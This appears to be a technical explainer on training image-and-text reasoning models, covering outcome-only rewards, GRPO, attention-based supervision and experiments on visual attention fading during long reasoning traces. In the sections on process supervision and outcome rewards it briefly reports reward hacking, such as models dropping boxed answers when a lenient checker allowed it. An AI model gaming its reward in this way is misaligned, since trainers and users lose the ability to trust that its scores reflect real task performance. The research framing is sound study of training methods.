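# Supervising answers, reasoning steps and visual attention when training multimodal reasoning models

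## How multimodal reasoning models are trained and what counts as hallucination

A multimodal reasoning model is a neural network that takes an image and a question and writes out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before answering. Developers build such models by joining an image encoder to a large language model and training the combination, usually on worked examples first and then by reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own responses. The score usually depends only on the final answer, because a program can compare an answer with a key far more easily than it can check a trace. A model can therefore receive the full score for a response with a correct answer even if the trace misdescribes the image.

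A hallucination is a statement that the image contradicts or does not support. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to reduce hallucinations by training on the network's attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each generated word draws on each part of the image. It is still unclear whether this reduces hallucination without lowering accuracy on problems that need reasoning.

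### From image to answer

A model might be given a drawing of a triangle with "40°" printed at corner A and "60°" at corner B, and asked for the angle at C. Most current models would process this with an image encoder, a module that fuses image and text, and a language model, according to the survey *From Perception to Reasoning* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes an Alibaba model that many attention experiments start from. Its encoder cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector of features for each. A small two-layer network then combines the vectors from each group of four neighbouring patches into one vector, called a visual token, which is the same size as the language model's word vectors (3,584 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter version).

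Each visual token in Qwen2.5-VL covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a drawing of 896 by 896 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemma 3 averages 4,096 patches from an image of the same size into 256 visual tokens. Each of these tokens covers 56 by 56 pixels, an area that can contain an entire small printed label.

The language model receives the visual tokens and the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words), then generates its response one token at a time. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that the model can attend only to earlier positions at each step. The model generates the reasoning trace before the answer, so the answer draws on both the image and the trace, including any mistakes in the trace.

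Attention is the operation that does the drawing. Every layer of the language model turns the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ the length of a key, the formula from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V .$$

For a single generated token at position $t$, the softmax gives each available position $j$ the weight

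$$a_{t,j}=\frac{\exp(q_t\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{i\le t}\exp(q_t\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})} .$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes each row of weights as a probability vector over the tokens that position $t$ reads from. The output is the average of the value vectors under those weights. Because the total is fixed, putting more weight on text leaves less for the image, and a long trace adds a lot of text.

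The attention share of a generated token is the fraction of its weight that falls on visual tokens. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Pivot Points and Visual Anchoring*, compute it one layer at a time and average over the layer's attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with separate parameters:

$$\text{share}(t)=\sum_{j\in I}\bar a_{t,j},$$

where $I$ is the set of visual tokens and $\bar a_{t,j}$ is the weight $a_{t,j}$ averaged over the heads. A share of 0.2 means that a fifth of the weight lands on the image. The figure depends on the layer, and researchers choose differently. Qian and colleagues concentrate on layers 11 to 20, whereas *Look Again, Think Slowly* (2025) uses the last layer, so a share from one paper is hard to compare with a share from another. Nor does the share carry any information about location: a token that puts half its weight on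 a blank margin scores the same as one that puts half on the label at corner A. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VAttnPO*, go to the other extreme. They rescale the weights on the image so that these alone sum to one, which discards the share and keeps only the pattern of where attention falls.

### Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning starts from complete examples, each with an image $v$, a question $x$, a trace $z$ and an answer $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ so that each token of the example becomes more probable given everything before it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Chain*, write the loss, which they average over the training examples, as a sum over trace and answer:

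$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(z_t\mid v,x,z_{<t})-\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid v,x,z,y_{<t}).$$

In this sum, the "40" in "angle A is 40°" is one token among perhaps hundreds, and a model can lower the total substantially just by learning how geometry solutions are usually written. *Logit Lens Supervision* makes the related observation that next-token prediction does not reward a model for preserving the image content its visual tokens started with.

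Fine-tuning mostly serves as preparation. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how a later Alibaba model was post-trained, first by fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, then by distillation, where the model learns from stronger teacher models, and finally by reinforcement learning.

For that last phase most of the work on attention guidance uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for text-only mathematics. The model samples a group of $G$ complete responses to the same question. Each one, trace and answer together, is a rollout. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question; *Faithful-MR1* (2026), an image-and-text method that returns below, samples eight. Every rollout $i$ gets a reward $R_i$, and its advantage is

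$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)} .$$

The update makes a rollout's tokens more probable if its reward is above the group's mean (a positive advantage) and less probable if it is below (a negative advantage). GRPO uses the group mean as its estimate of expected reward, whereas an older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a separate network to make that estimate (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*).

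For one question, the quantity that training maximizes is an average over the tokens $t$ of each rollout and then over the rollouts $i$ of the group:

$$\underset{i}{\text{mean}}\ \underset{t}{\text{mean}}\ \min\!\big[\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big]-\beta D_{\text{KL}} .$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the $t$-th token of rollout $i$ under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping limits how much an update can increase the objective by changing this ratio, and the last term penalizes drift from a fixed reference model. The advantage $\hat A_i$ has no index $t$, so every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, whether it is part of a misread label or a correct subtraction.

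### What a trainer can supervise

In the triangle example the angle at C is 180° − 40° − 60° = 80°. Suppose the model produces these four rollouts:

| Rollout | Trace | Answer | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Reads A as 40° and B as 60°, subtracts both from 180° | 80° | 1 |
| Swapped labels | Reads A as 60° and B as 40°, subtracts both from 180° | 80° | 1 |
| Misread angle | Reads A as 50° and B as 60°, subtracts both from 180° | 70° | 0 |
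| Contradiction | Reads A as 40° and B as 60°, then treats the triangle as equilateral | 60° | 0 |

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct. It scores the swapped labels as highly as the accurate reading because the sum of the two angles is the same. It also gives the two failures the same penalty, so it penalizes the contradictory rollout's correct readings as much as its false claim.

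Process supervision gives feedback on the written steps, often through a process reward model, a separate model that scores each step. A good one would give "angle A is 60°" in the swapped rollout a low score even though the final answer is correct. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for process supervision. It places a reward at the end of every step, normalizes all the step rewards in the group together, and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized rewards from its own step onwards, so tokens in one rollout no longer all share the same advantage. Yao and colleagues note that process supervision makes the design more complex, requires more computation, and risks reward hacking, where a model learns to raise its score without doing the task better.

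Attention guidance acts on the network's internal computation as it generates text. A trainer might encourage attention to the visual tokens around corner A when the model writes the size of angle A. This signal would catch the error in the swapped rollout if attention fell on the wrong corner, but not if attention fell on the right corner and the model still misread "40" as "60". It might also miss the error in the contradictory rollout, whose readings were right. *Faithful-MR1* distinguishes perception failures, in which the trace starts from misread evidence, from what it terms the perception-reasoning disconnect, in which the model reads the evidence correctly but later drops or contradicts it. The remedy for the disconnect is faithful use, which means carrying a correctly perceived fact through the derivation unchanged.

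### Loss, reward and credit weight

Training can use attention as a loss, as a reward, or as a weight in credit assignment, and this choice determines what the attention signal can change.

An attention loss has a gradient that runs back through the softmax into the parameters that produce queries and keys. The first training stage of *Faithful-MR1* is a clear case. The model's response begins with an instruction to gather the relevant visual evidence into a special focus token, and annotators' boxes, or an equivalent labelling, mark where that evidence lies. With $s$ the part of the focus token's attention that falls inside the boxes and $\tau$ a target, the loss for one attention head is

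$$-\tau\log s-(1-\tau)\log(1-s),$$

which is smallest when $s=\tau$. *Faithful-MR1* sets $\tau$ to 0.8. This moves attention directly, whatever text the model goes on to write, but someone has to supply the target. *Attend to Evidence* (2026) brings a comparable loss into reinforcement learning and applies it only to rollouts whose reward passes a threshold. *Reinforced Attention Learning* (2026) does without marked regions and takes its targets from the model's own rollouts, pulling attention towards the patterns of those with positive advantage and pushing it away from the patterns of the rest.

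An attention reward is a number that the trainer computes from a finished rollout and adds to that rollout's score. Qian and colleagues add one to the answer reward in GRPO, and *Look Again, Think Slowly* uses a weighted sum of accuracy, visual attention and correct format. GRPO treats the reward as a constant, so no gradient passes from it into the attention weights. The update can only make the tokens of high-scoring rollouts more probable, and attention changes only as a side effect. If all rollouts in a group earn the same attention reward, it favours none of them. *Faithful-MR1* also uses an attention reward in its second stage, which is binary and available only to rollouts that answer correctly.

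As a credit weight, attention leaves the reward alone and changes how a rollout's advantage spreads over its tokens. Zheng and colleagues replace the uniform $\hat A_i$ with

$$\tilde A_{i,t}=\hat A_i+\alpha d_{i,t},\qquad \sum_t d_{i,t}=0,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction. The term $d_{i,t}$ is positive for tokens whose attention pattern over the image resembles, more than the rollout's average does, the pattern the same model produces when it processes the known correct answer. It is negative for tokens that resemble it less. The corrections cancel, so the mean advantage of the rollout stays where the answer check put it. They too pass no gradient through attention. *Credit Where It is Due* (2026) likewise substitutes token-level advantages built from attention weights for the uniform one.

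### Hallucination in the trace and in the answer

The rollout that swaps the labels hallucinates only in its trace, while the one that misreads A as 50° also carries the error into its answer. An evaluation that checks only answers would detect only the second hallucination. How much that matters depends on how often errors in the trace reach the answer.

In image description, hallucinations in the reasoning trace usually carry over to the answer. Fang and colleagues scored traces and answers separately with CHAIR, a metric that counts objects mentioned in a description but absent from the image. For the two reasoning models they tested, most answers that followed a hallucinated trace also hallucinated, though a fair number did not. Answers that followed a trace without hallucinations almost always had none either. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought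 Models* (2026) found a correlation above 0.96 between the hallucination rates of traces and answers.

*MM-THEBench* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much weaker connection. It tested 14 reasoning models on 1,340 questions about images and videos, with annotated reasoning steps, and sorted hallucinations into errors of knowledge, perception and reasoning. Perception errors were the most frequent but rarely led to a wrong answer, while reasoning errors were far more strongly associated with wrong answers. The two results probably differ because the tasks differ. A description repeats the objects named in the trace, so a false object is easily carried into it. Most of the questions in *MM-THEBench* are multiple choice, and a model can misread a good deal and still choose the right option, as with the swapped labels.

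Huang and colleagues also define hallucination more broadly, to include conflicts with factual knowledge and with the logic of the argument. An arithmetic slip after two correct readings of the triangle could count under their definition, even though the model perceived the image correctly. Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking answered 70.6% of the image questions correctly but scored only 31.8 out of 100 for agreement between its steps and the annotated ones. Every superfluous or false step lowers the agreement score, so a low score does not necessarily mean frequent hallucination. The same model scored 94.1 on their separate measure of freedom from hallucination.

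Five benchmarks recur in this literature, the first three for hallucination and the other two for mathematical reasoning, and the usual scoring covers the final response and leaves the trace unexamined:

- POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether a particular object is present in an image.
- HallusionBench asks about images, charts and altered versions of them, to test whether answers follow the picture when it conflicts with prior knowledge or creates an illusion.
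- MMHal-Bench poses open-ended questions about photographs, and a language model grades the replies for hallucinated content.
- MathVista tests mathematical reasoning over charts, diagrams, geometry figures and photographs.
- MathVerse presents each diagram problem in several versions that move information between the text and the figure, to test whether a model actually uses the diagram.

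## Measuring whether a model stops using the image as it reasons

A low score on one of these benchmarks does not show what caused the errors. A model that writes "angle A is 50°" may have misread a 40° label at the start, or it may have read the label correctly, written two hundred more words, and then put 50° because that figure is common in such problems. Extra attention to the image late in the trace could help with the second error but would do little for the first, so a trainer needs to know which is occurring.

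Researchers usually record the share of attention on the image at successive positions and layers, lengthen or shorten the reasoning trace, and compare hallucination rates. Each step is easy to run but has at least one confound.

### Recording attention along the trace

In *Don't Blink*, Raghu and Pandev (2026) took 300 questions each from MathVista, HallusionBench and MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of expert-level science and engineering questions. Two annotators drew boxes around all the parts of each image needed to answer the question. Three reasoning models answered the questions, and the researchers measured attention at seven positions: the first token of the trace, the points 40%, 60% and 80% of the way through it, its last token, and two positions in the answer. At each position they computed the attention share and the part of it that fell inside the boxes.

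Both quantities fell between the first position and the last for every model on every benchmark. Attention inside the boxes fell by more than half in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and by 91% in the worst. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026) found a similar curve in eight models of 2 to 38 billion parameters in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*. Attention to the image peaked within the first few tens of generated tokens and then declined, while attention to the model's own earlier text kept rising.

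The choice of layers affects the result. Raghu and Pandev averaged over six layers per model, chosen for how well each layer's attention separated visual tokens inside annotated boxes from those outside. The best layers were the first six in two Qwen3-VL models and layers 15 to 20 in GLM-4.6V-Flash. Sammani and Deligiannis instead measured how much attention each layer gives to the image. In other Qwen3-VL models, they found that this attention peaked in the middle of the network and was much weaker at both ends. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) likewise reports weak visual attention in shallow layers, where the system prompt receives an excessive amount. The layers that attend most to the image are therefore not necessarily the ones whose attention best picks out the evidence, and an average over the whole network combines both kinds of layer.

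The image's share of attention can also fall just because the trace gets longer, leaving less of the fixed total for the image. *Look on Demand* (2026) calls this dilution. Suppose a drawing gives 1,024 visual tokens, the prompt adds 100 text tokens, and every token has the same attention score. The image's share starts at 1,024/1,124, or 0.91. After 1,000 generated tokens it is 1,024/2,124, or 0.48, although the scores on the image have not changed.

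One correction is to divide the average weight on a visual token by the average weight on any token. With $N$ visual tokens among $M$ tokens in total, this gives

$$R=\text{share}\times\frac{M}{N},$$

which equals 1 at both points in the example. Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim*, use this ratio to compare attention heads, and it would serve equally well to compare positions. A trainer can also track attention to the question, whose length is fixed too. Pure dilution shrinks the weights on the image and the question by the same factor, so a fall in one relative to the other must have another cause.

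The figures Raghu and Pandev report are consistent with dilution, although they argue that the loss of attention inside the boxes rules out harmless redistribution. In both Qwen models, the fraction of image attention that fell inside the boxes rose during the trace, so the evidence there lost weight because the image as a whole did.

Low visual attention tends to accompany errors. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* (2026) reports that tokens in the lowest 30% for visual attention are hallucinated markedly more often than the rest, and Qian and colleagues find that attention in the middle layers is weaker and more diffuse at hallucinated tokens. But late tokens have low attention anyway, and the model has had more chances to make a mistake by the time it generates them. A fair comparison would therefore match tokens by position.

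The association between low image attention and error seems to depend on the task. In a regression controlling for response length, Raghu and Pandev found that confident answers with little image attention were unusually likely to be wrong on MMMU-Pro for two of the three models. They found no such pattern on MathVista. They also built a monitor that discards the 5% of accepted answers with the least image attention over the trace and accepts others in their place. For GLM-4.6V-Flash, this lowered the error rate among accepted answers by 1.9 percentage points on MMMU-Pro and raised it by 1.9 points on MathVista. Many MathVista problems become algebra once the model has read the figure, so the image adds little after that.

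### Changing the length of the trace

The main experiment on length comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* They varied the length of the trace in five reasoning models, on six benchmarks, by three methods. The first sets a hard limit on the number of tokens. The second stops the model partway and appends the word "Wait", which prompts it to continue. The third, latent state steering, changes the network's internal vectors. It averages the hidden states at each layer $\ell$ over long traces and over short ones, and adds a multiple of the difference to the hidden state $S^\ell$ during generation:

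$$d^{\ell}=\bar S^{\ell}_{\text{long}}-\bar S^{\ell}_{\text{short}},\qquad S^{\ell}\leftarrow S^{\ell}+\alpha d^{\ell}.$$

Values of $\alpha$ between −0.15 and 0.15 shorten or lengthen the trace.

As reasoning traces got longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell on both perception and reasoning questions. Longer traces worked best on MathVista, while performance on hallucination questions peaked with short or moderate ones. Keeping the format of a trace but removing its content made both kinds of task worse, so the shortest trace is not the safest. A trainer who compared only a medium length with a very long one would see hallucination rise with length but miss the range where longer traces improve accuracy.

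Liu and colleagues also assembled RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. For open-ended perception questions, a language model grades each response from 0 to 6, and a grade below 3 counts as a hallucination. Their results for the 7-billion-parameter models were as follows, with average lengths in tokens:

| Model | Training | Perception accuracy | Length, perception | Reasoning accuracy | Length, reasoning | RH-AUC |
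|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Fine-tuning, then RL | 55.7% | 163 | 44.2% | 457 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | Fine-tuning, then RL | 59.2% | 188 | 48.9% | 460 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3% | 110 | 50.4% | 435 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0% | 140 | 54.0% | 451 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3% | 140 | 54.0% | 430 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3% | 90 | 51.8% | 262 | 0.63 |

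The two models with the longest responses to perception questions are the least accurate on them. They are also the only two in the table that had supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning (RL), so the comparison cannot separate the effect of length from that of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues suspect the fine-tuning, which they think teaches models to imitate rigid reasoning paths, but they did not retrain any model to test this.

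The last column, RH-AUC, summarizes the results across all trace lengths. It is the area under the curve of perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy, with one point for each trace length and both accuracies rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A high value means that a model can reason at greater length without losing much perception accuracy, but not that the model is accurate overall. For example, R1-OneVision has the same RH-AUC as LLM-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model that is 7 points worse on perception.

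Liu and colleagues show the decline in attention to visual tokens as heat maps, without exact values. When they lengthened a trace, attention to these tokens fell and attention to the instructions rose. In one example, a model correctly reported a gray wall after a trace of normal length but got it wrong after a longer one. Dilution alone would not explain the shift towards the instructions, because they also stay the same length as the trace grows, so attention to them should have fallen too. But the traces were lengthened by latent state steering, which alters the vectors from which the network computes its queries and keys, so the steering itself may have caused some of the shift. Repeating the measurement with traces extended by "Wait" would help to settle this.

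### Reasoning models against their base models

A simpler method is to compare a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. Liu and colleagues did this for eight reasoning models built on Qwen2.5-VL, using five benchmarks of perception and hallucination. All eight did worse than their base models, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. On the four benchmarks where they separated the training methods, the base model scored highest, followed by models trained with reinforcement learning alone, then models fine-tuned before reinforcement learning. The reasoning models also gave less attention to visual tokens, particularly in the deeper layers.

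Fang and colleagues found the same pattern on 300 photographs. R1-Onevision and MM-Eureka both gave less attention to the image and more to text than Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Both also hallucinated more on AMBER, a set of yes-or-no questions about the existence, attributes and relations of objects. Two research groups agree on the direction of the effect, though both worked with a single family of base models. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because a reasoning model differs from its base in training data and reward as well as output length.

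They found that a trace without hallucinations is almost always followed by an answer without them, which suggests a different target, the text of the trace. By itself this is a correlation, since a photograph that is easy to describe will yield both a clean trace and a clean answer. When the trace did contain hallucinations, the answers contained them more often than those of the base model, which wrote no trace. This at least fits the idea that a bad trace does harm.

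Fang and colleagues then shortened the traces by removing the 10% of tokens that a separate model rated least important, and fine-tuned each reasoning model on its own shortened traces, with its answers unchanged. The share of captions that mention an absent object fell in four of the five models, for instance from 44.0% to 40.7% in MM-Eureka, but rose from 36.7% to 40.0% in R1-Onevision. In a second stage, they had a stronger model correct the traces and trained each model to prefer the corrected versions. In Orsta-R1, shortening alone lowered the rate from 40.7% to 39.7%, and the two stages together lowered it to 35.3%.

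It is hard to credit all of this to cleaner traces, because the preferred examples also contained the reference answer. Orsta-R1's rate rose to 37.3% without the part of the loss that compares traces alone, and to 39.7% without the part that compares whole responses.

### Taking the image away

Attention weights may not measure how much the image contributes to an answer. A more direct test is to delete the image partway through the response. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran this test on QVQ-72B-Preview, an Alibaba reasoning model, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They divided each reasoning trace into eight equal parts, kept the first few as text, erased everything the model had computed from the image, and had the model finish the response. They excluded the 30.9% of MathVista questions that the model could answer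 without the image. On the remaining questions, accuracy was 43.1% with the image present throughout and 40.9% when it was removed at the halfway point. Removing the image early lowered accuracy by about 20%.

They call this visual forgetting and consider it a defect. But the model may equally stop using the image because its reasoning trace already contains the information it needs. Once it has written that two angles of a triangle, A and B, are 40° and 60°, it can subtract both from 180° without the drawing. It can no longer correct a misreading, but this can lower final-answer accuracy only where the model would otherwise have checked the image again.

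Sammani and Deligiannis deleted all visual tokens after 50, 100, 200 or 300 generated tokens. Their deletion is milder, because the prompt's text tokens come after the image in the input and the network keeps the vectors it computed for them, which may still carry visual information. For Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy changed as follows:

| Benchmark | Image kept | Deleted at 50 | Deleted at 100 | Deleted at 200 |
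|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath (mathematics) | 72.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| LogicVista (logic) | 50.9% | 34.4% | 42.9% | 49.1% |
| HallusionBench | 73.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% | 73.9% |

They conclude that models depend much less on the image after about 200 tokens. There are exceptions, such as Qwen3-VL-32B, which still lost more than 5 points on LogicVista when the image was deleted at that point. Many responses are also too short for a late deletion to affect them. On HallusionBench, the deletion at 200 tokens removed only 1.3% of the prompt on average, against 53.5% for the deletion at 50. These averages count a response as zero if it had already ended before the deletion or if it ran longer than it did with the image. The result at 50 tokens is therefore the informative one for that benchmark. With the image deleted at that point, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered questions about visual illusions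 and altered charts as well as before.

*More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) tested the opposite intervention, reinserting the image at regular intervals during the trace, and gained about 1.5% over ordinary reasoning. Prompting the model to look back at the image at the same intervals also helped, but less. Models seem to benefit from a second look, though the gain is small compared with the near-total loss of attention to the image recorded in the same study.

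### Associative steps and scattered attention

Two other diagnoses do not depend on a gradual loss of attention. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* argues that attention to the image also decays in models that write no trace, so the decay is not specific to reasoning models. In its experiment, GPT-5 labelled segments of traces from R1-Onevision-7B as normal or "divergent", meaning the model was associating freely instead of describing what the image shows, and three annotators checked the labels. Divergent segments contained hallucinations about five times as often as normal ones.

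The labels may not be independent of the outcome, since annotators are likely to label a sentence about something absent from the picture as an association. An intervention provides stronger evidence for the claim. The researchers computed a score called visual entropy, which is high when the visual tokens don't clearly support the next word, and made high-scoring words less probable during divergent steps. In GRIT-3B, another reasoning model, the share of captions with an absent object fell from 23.8% to 16.0%, and accuracy on one part of POPE rose from 78.1% to 81.0%. If this diagnosis is right, the kind of step matters more than its position, so a trainer would penalize unsupported associations wherever they occur but not long calculations.

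Peng and colleagues examined wrong answers on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, and found that most of them followed traces whose descriptions of the image were largely correct. These failures resemble the contradictory rollout in the triangle example, where the model reads both angles properly and then ignores them. Their explanation is that attention scatters. To measure this they divide the average weight on the relevant region $B$ by the average weight over the whole image $I$:

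$$\Gamma=\frac{\text{mean}_{j\in B}\;a_j}{\text{mean}_{j\in I}\;a_j}.$$

A $\Gamma$ above 1 means the relevant region gets more than its proportional share. Across 1,450 questions and seven models, correct answers had higher values than wrong ones. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered both $\Gamma$ and accuracy compared with asking for a direct answer. A prompt that directed the model to the relevant region raised both.

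$\Gamma$ compares one part of the image with the whole, so dilution cannot change it. Peng and colleagues also took the attention weights from the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, so the scatter they observed came from the request to reason. A shorter trace would not have prevented it.

### Rescaling attention heads as a test of cause

Hard questions may cause both low attention to the image and wrong answers, in which case raising attention would not improve the answers. An experimenter can rule this out by keeping the model, image and question fixed and changing only what some attention heads contribute.

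Peng and colleagues first selected attention heads that attend strongly to the image and concentrate on small areas of it, five per layer in the smaller models, and set their attention to visual tokens to zero. TextVQA accuracy in Qwen2.5-VL-3B dropped from 87.6% to 24.3%. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads lowered it only to 83.4%. The selected heads are clearly necessary for reading the image, but this does not establish that scattered attention in them causes ordinary errors. To test that, they increased the heads' attention to regions relevant to the question, with mixed results. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 66.7% to 74.0% on HaloQuest, a hallucination benchmark, but barely changed on MMStar, a general one. Qwen3-VL-30B lost about a point on HaloQuest.

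Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) also test reasoning in *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, where they attribute hallucinations to failures in two groups of attention heads. Perception heads lie in shallow layers and give a large share of their attention to the image. When they fail, the model misses visual evidence. Reasoning heads lie deeper and attend almost entirely to text, and when they fail, the model loses track of its own earlier steps. Lu, Chu and colleagues inspected 200 hallucinations by hand and attributed about 16% to perception, 20% to reasoning and 10% to both, leaving more than half unassigned.

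The intervention multiplies the output of each selected head by a constant before the layer combines its heads. In Ocean-R1 the constant was 1.16 for perception heads and 1.30 for reasoning heads. The attention weights themselves stay as they were, so a head reads the same tokens as before and simply has more influence. Lu and colleagues report an average gain of 4.2 points over three models and five benchmarks, and they also amplified each group separately:

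| Model | Benchmark | Unmodified | Perception heads | Reasoning heads | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | MathVista | 63.5% | 69.2% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | HallusionBench | 64.8% | 65.8% | 65.3% | 68.2% |
| Ocean-R1-7B | MathVista | 54.6% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 59.3% |
| Ocean-R1-7B | HallusionBench | 49.4% | 48.2% | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| R1-Onevision-7B | MathVista | 59.9% | 59.2% | 59.3% | 60.1% |
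| R1-Onevision-7B | HallusionBench | 58.3% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 60.8% |

Amplifying the heads that attend to text (reasoning heads) raised Ocean-R1's score on a hallucination benchmark by 5 points, while amplifying the heads that attend to the image (perception heads) left the score unchanged or slightly lower. These results would be hard to predict from any correlation. In R1-Onevision, the perception heads helped more on the same benchmark. The two groups also interact. On MathVision, a set of competition problems, amplifying R1-Onevision's reasoning heads alone lowered its score by 3.9 points, whereas amplifying both groups raised it by 5.6.

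This shows that the contribution of certain heads affects accuracy in a given model, but not that those heads were already faulty, because strengthening a component that works well can compensate for a weak one elsewhere. A control that applied the same constants to random heads would strengthen the case. The closest Lu and colleagues come to this is reporting that performance declined as they loosened the thresholds and amplified more heads, from about 6% of the total to 18%. They also chose the boundaries between shallow and deep layers using benchmark results, which probably inflates the gains somewhat, and they scored only the answers, not the reasoning traces.

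### What a trainer may conclude from each measurement

A drop in the image's share of attention is not by itself a reason to change the training. It is worth investigating if attention to the image also falls relative to attention to the question, or if the remaining image attention moves away from the relevant region. Even then, the trainer should check that low attention predicts errors on the tasks that matter, since it may not on problems like those in MathVista.

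If hallucination changes with the length of the reasoning trace, the easiest remedy is to control the length, using the value that worked best in the sweep for that model and task. When a reasoning model hallucinates more than its base model, the increase comes from something in the later training, and the fine-tuning examples are as plausible a cause as the length of the traces.

Deleting the image is most useful when combined with reading the reasoning traces. Suppose deleting it halfway through a trace barely changes accuracy. If the angles in the first half are wrong, the trainer should work on how the model reads the image at the start, because a reward for attention near the end would come too late. If the angles are right but the conclusion is wrong, the reasoning steps need supervision. The case for keeping attention on the image throughout is clear only when a late deletion substantially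 lowers accuracy, as it does for Qwen3-VL-32B on LogicVista.

Rescaling heads is a way to try attention guidance without training the model. If increasing the influence of its perception heads improves a model, it is a reasonable candidate for training that strengthens visual attention. For a model that behaves like Ocean-R1, such training may act on the wrong heads.

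## Rewarding only the final answer

Yao and colleagues list 16 reinforcement learning methods for multimodal reasoning. Twelve reward only the outcome, and 11 of those check it with a rule instead of a trained judge. Attention guidance is usually added to such a reward, so anyone training a model needs to know what the reward achieves alone.

### Why trainers check only the answer

For a response $o$ to an image question with correct answer $a$, *HopChain* (2026) gives the standard reward as

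$$R(o,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer in } o \text{ is equivalent to } a,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The image affects the reward only through the answer key, because the reward function does not take the image as an input. A trainer therefore needs only questions with answers and a program that recognizes equivalent forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, and does not need anyone to label reasoning steps.

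In *MM-Eureka*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2025) describe how they trained one of the models in Liu and colleagues' comparison. The open-source library Math-Verify extracts the model's answer and compares it with the key. The reward is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't, plus 0.5 if the response is in the required format. The training set has 15,616 school mathematics problems with images. All are fill-in-the-blank, which limits how often wrong working earns the reward by reaching the right answer by luck.

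A fixed rule also avoids the risk that a model could learn to exploit a learned reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) avoided learned reward models for reasoning because of this risk. Rules have loopholes too, but a trainer can usually find and close them. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a checker that preferred boxed answers but also accepted unboxed ones, and their models gradually stopped boxing answers. A stricter checker ended this without lowering accuracy.

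Papers report substantial gains from rewarding only the final answer. *Ground What You See* (Pan, Gan and colleagues, 2026) found that plain GRPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 63.7% to 69.3% on MathVista, while supervised fine-tuning lowered it to 54.7%. The 7-billion-parameter MM-Eureka reached 73.0%, and training on mathematics alone also improved its answers in physics, chemistry and biology. Meng and colleagues doubt that the model acquired much new knowledge and think training mostly made it more likely to give correct answers it could already produce.

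Scoring intermediate steps can also take compute that would improve accuracy more if used for additional outcome-only training. Singh and colleagues compared outcome-only GRPO with a reward that cuts each solution at five points, samples four continuations from each cut, and scores a step by how much it raises the chance of a correct answer. In a text-only model with 1.5 billion parameters, the step reward led by 1.5 points after the same number of updates, but the continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, outcome-only training made 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. With equal training time, it finished 7.8 points ahead. Versions of the step reward that used less compute narrowed the gap, but none of the four step rewards they tested beat outcome-only training at equal time. The comparison measured only whether answers were correct,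 so it doesn't show whether step rewards would make the traces more truthful.

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose a trainer samples eight rollouts for the triangle problem and three of them answer 80°. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375\times0.625}\approx0.48$. The advantages are

$$\hat A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.375}{0.484}\approx+1.29,\qquad \hat A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.375}{0.484}\approx-0.77 .$$

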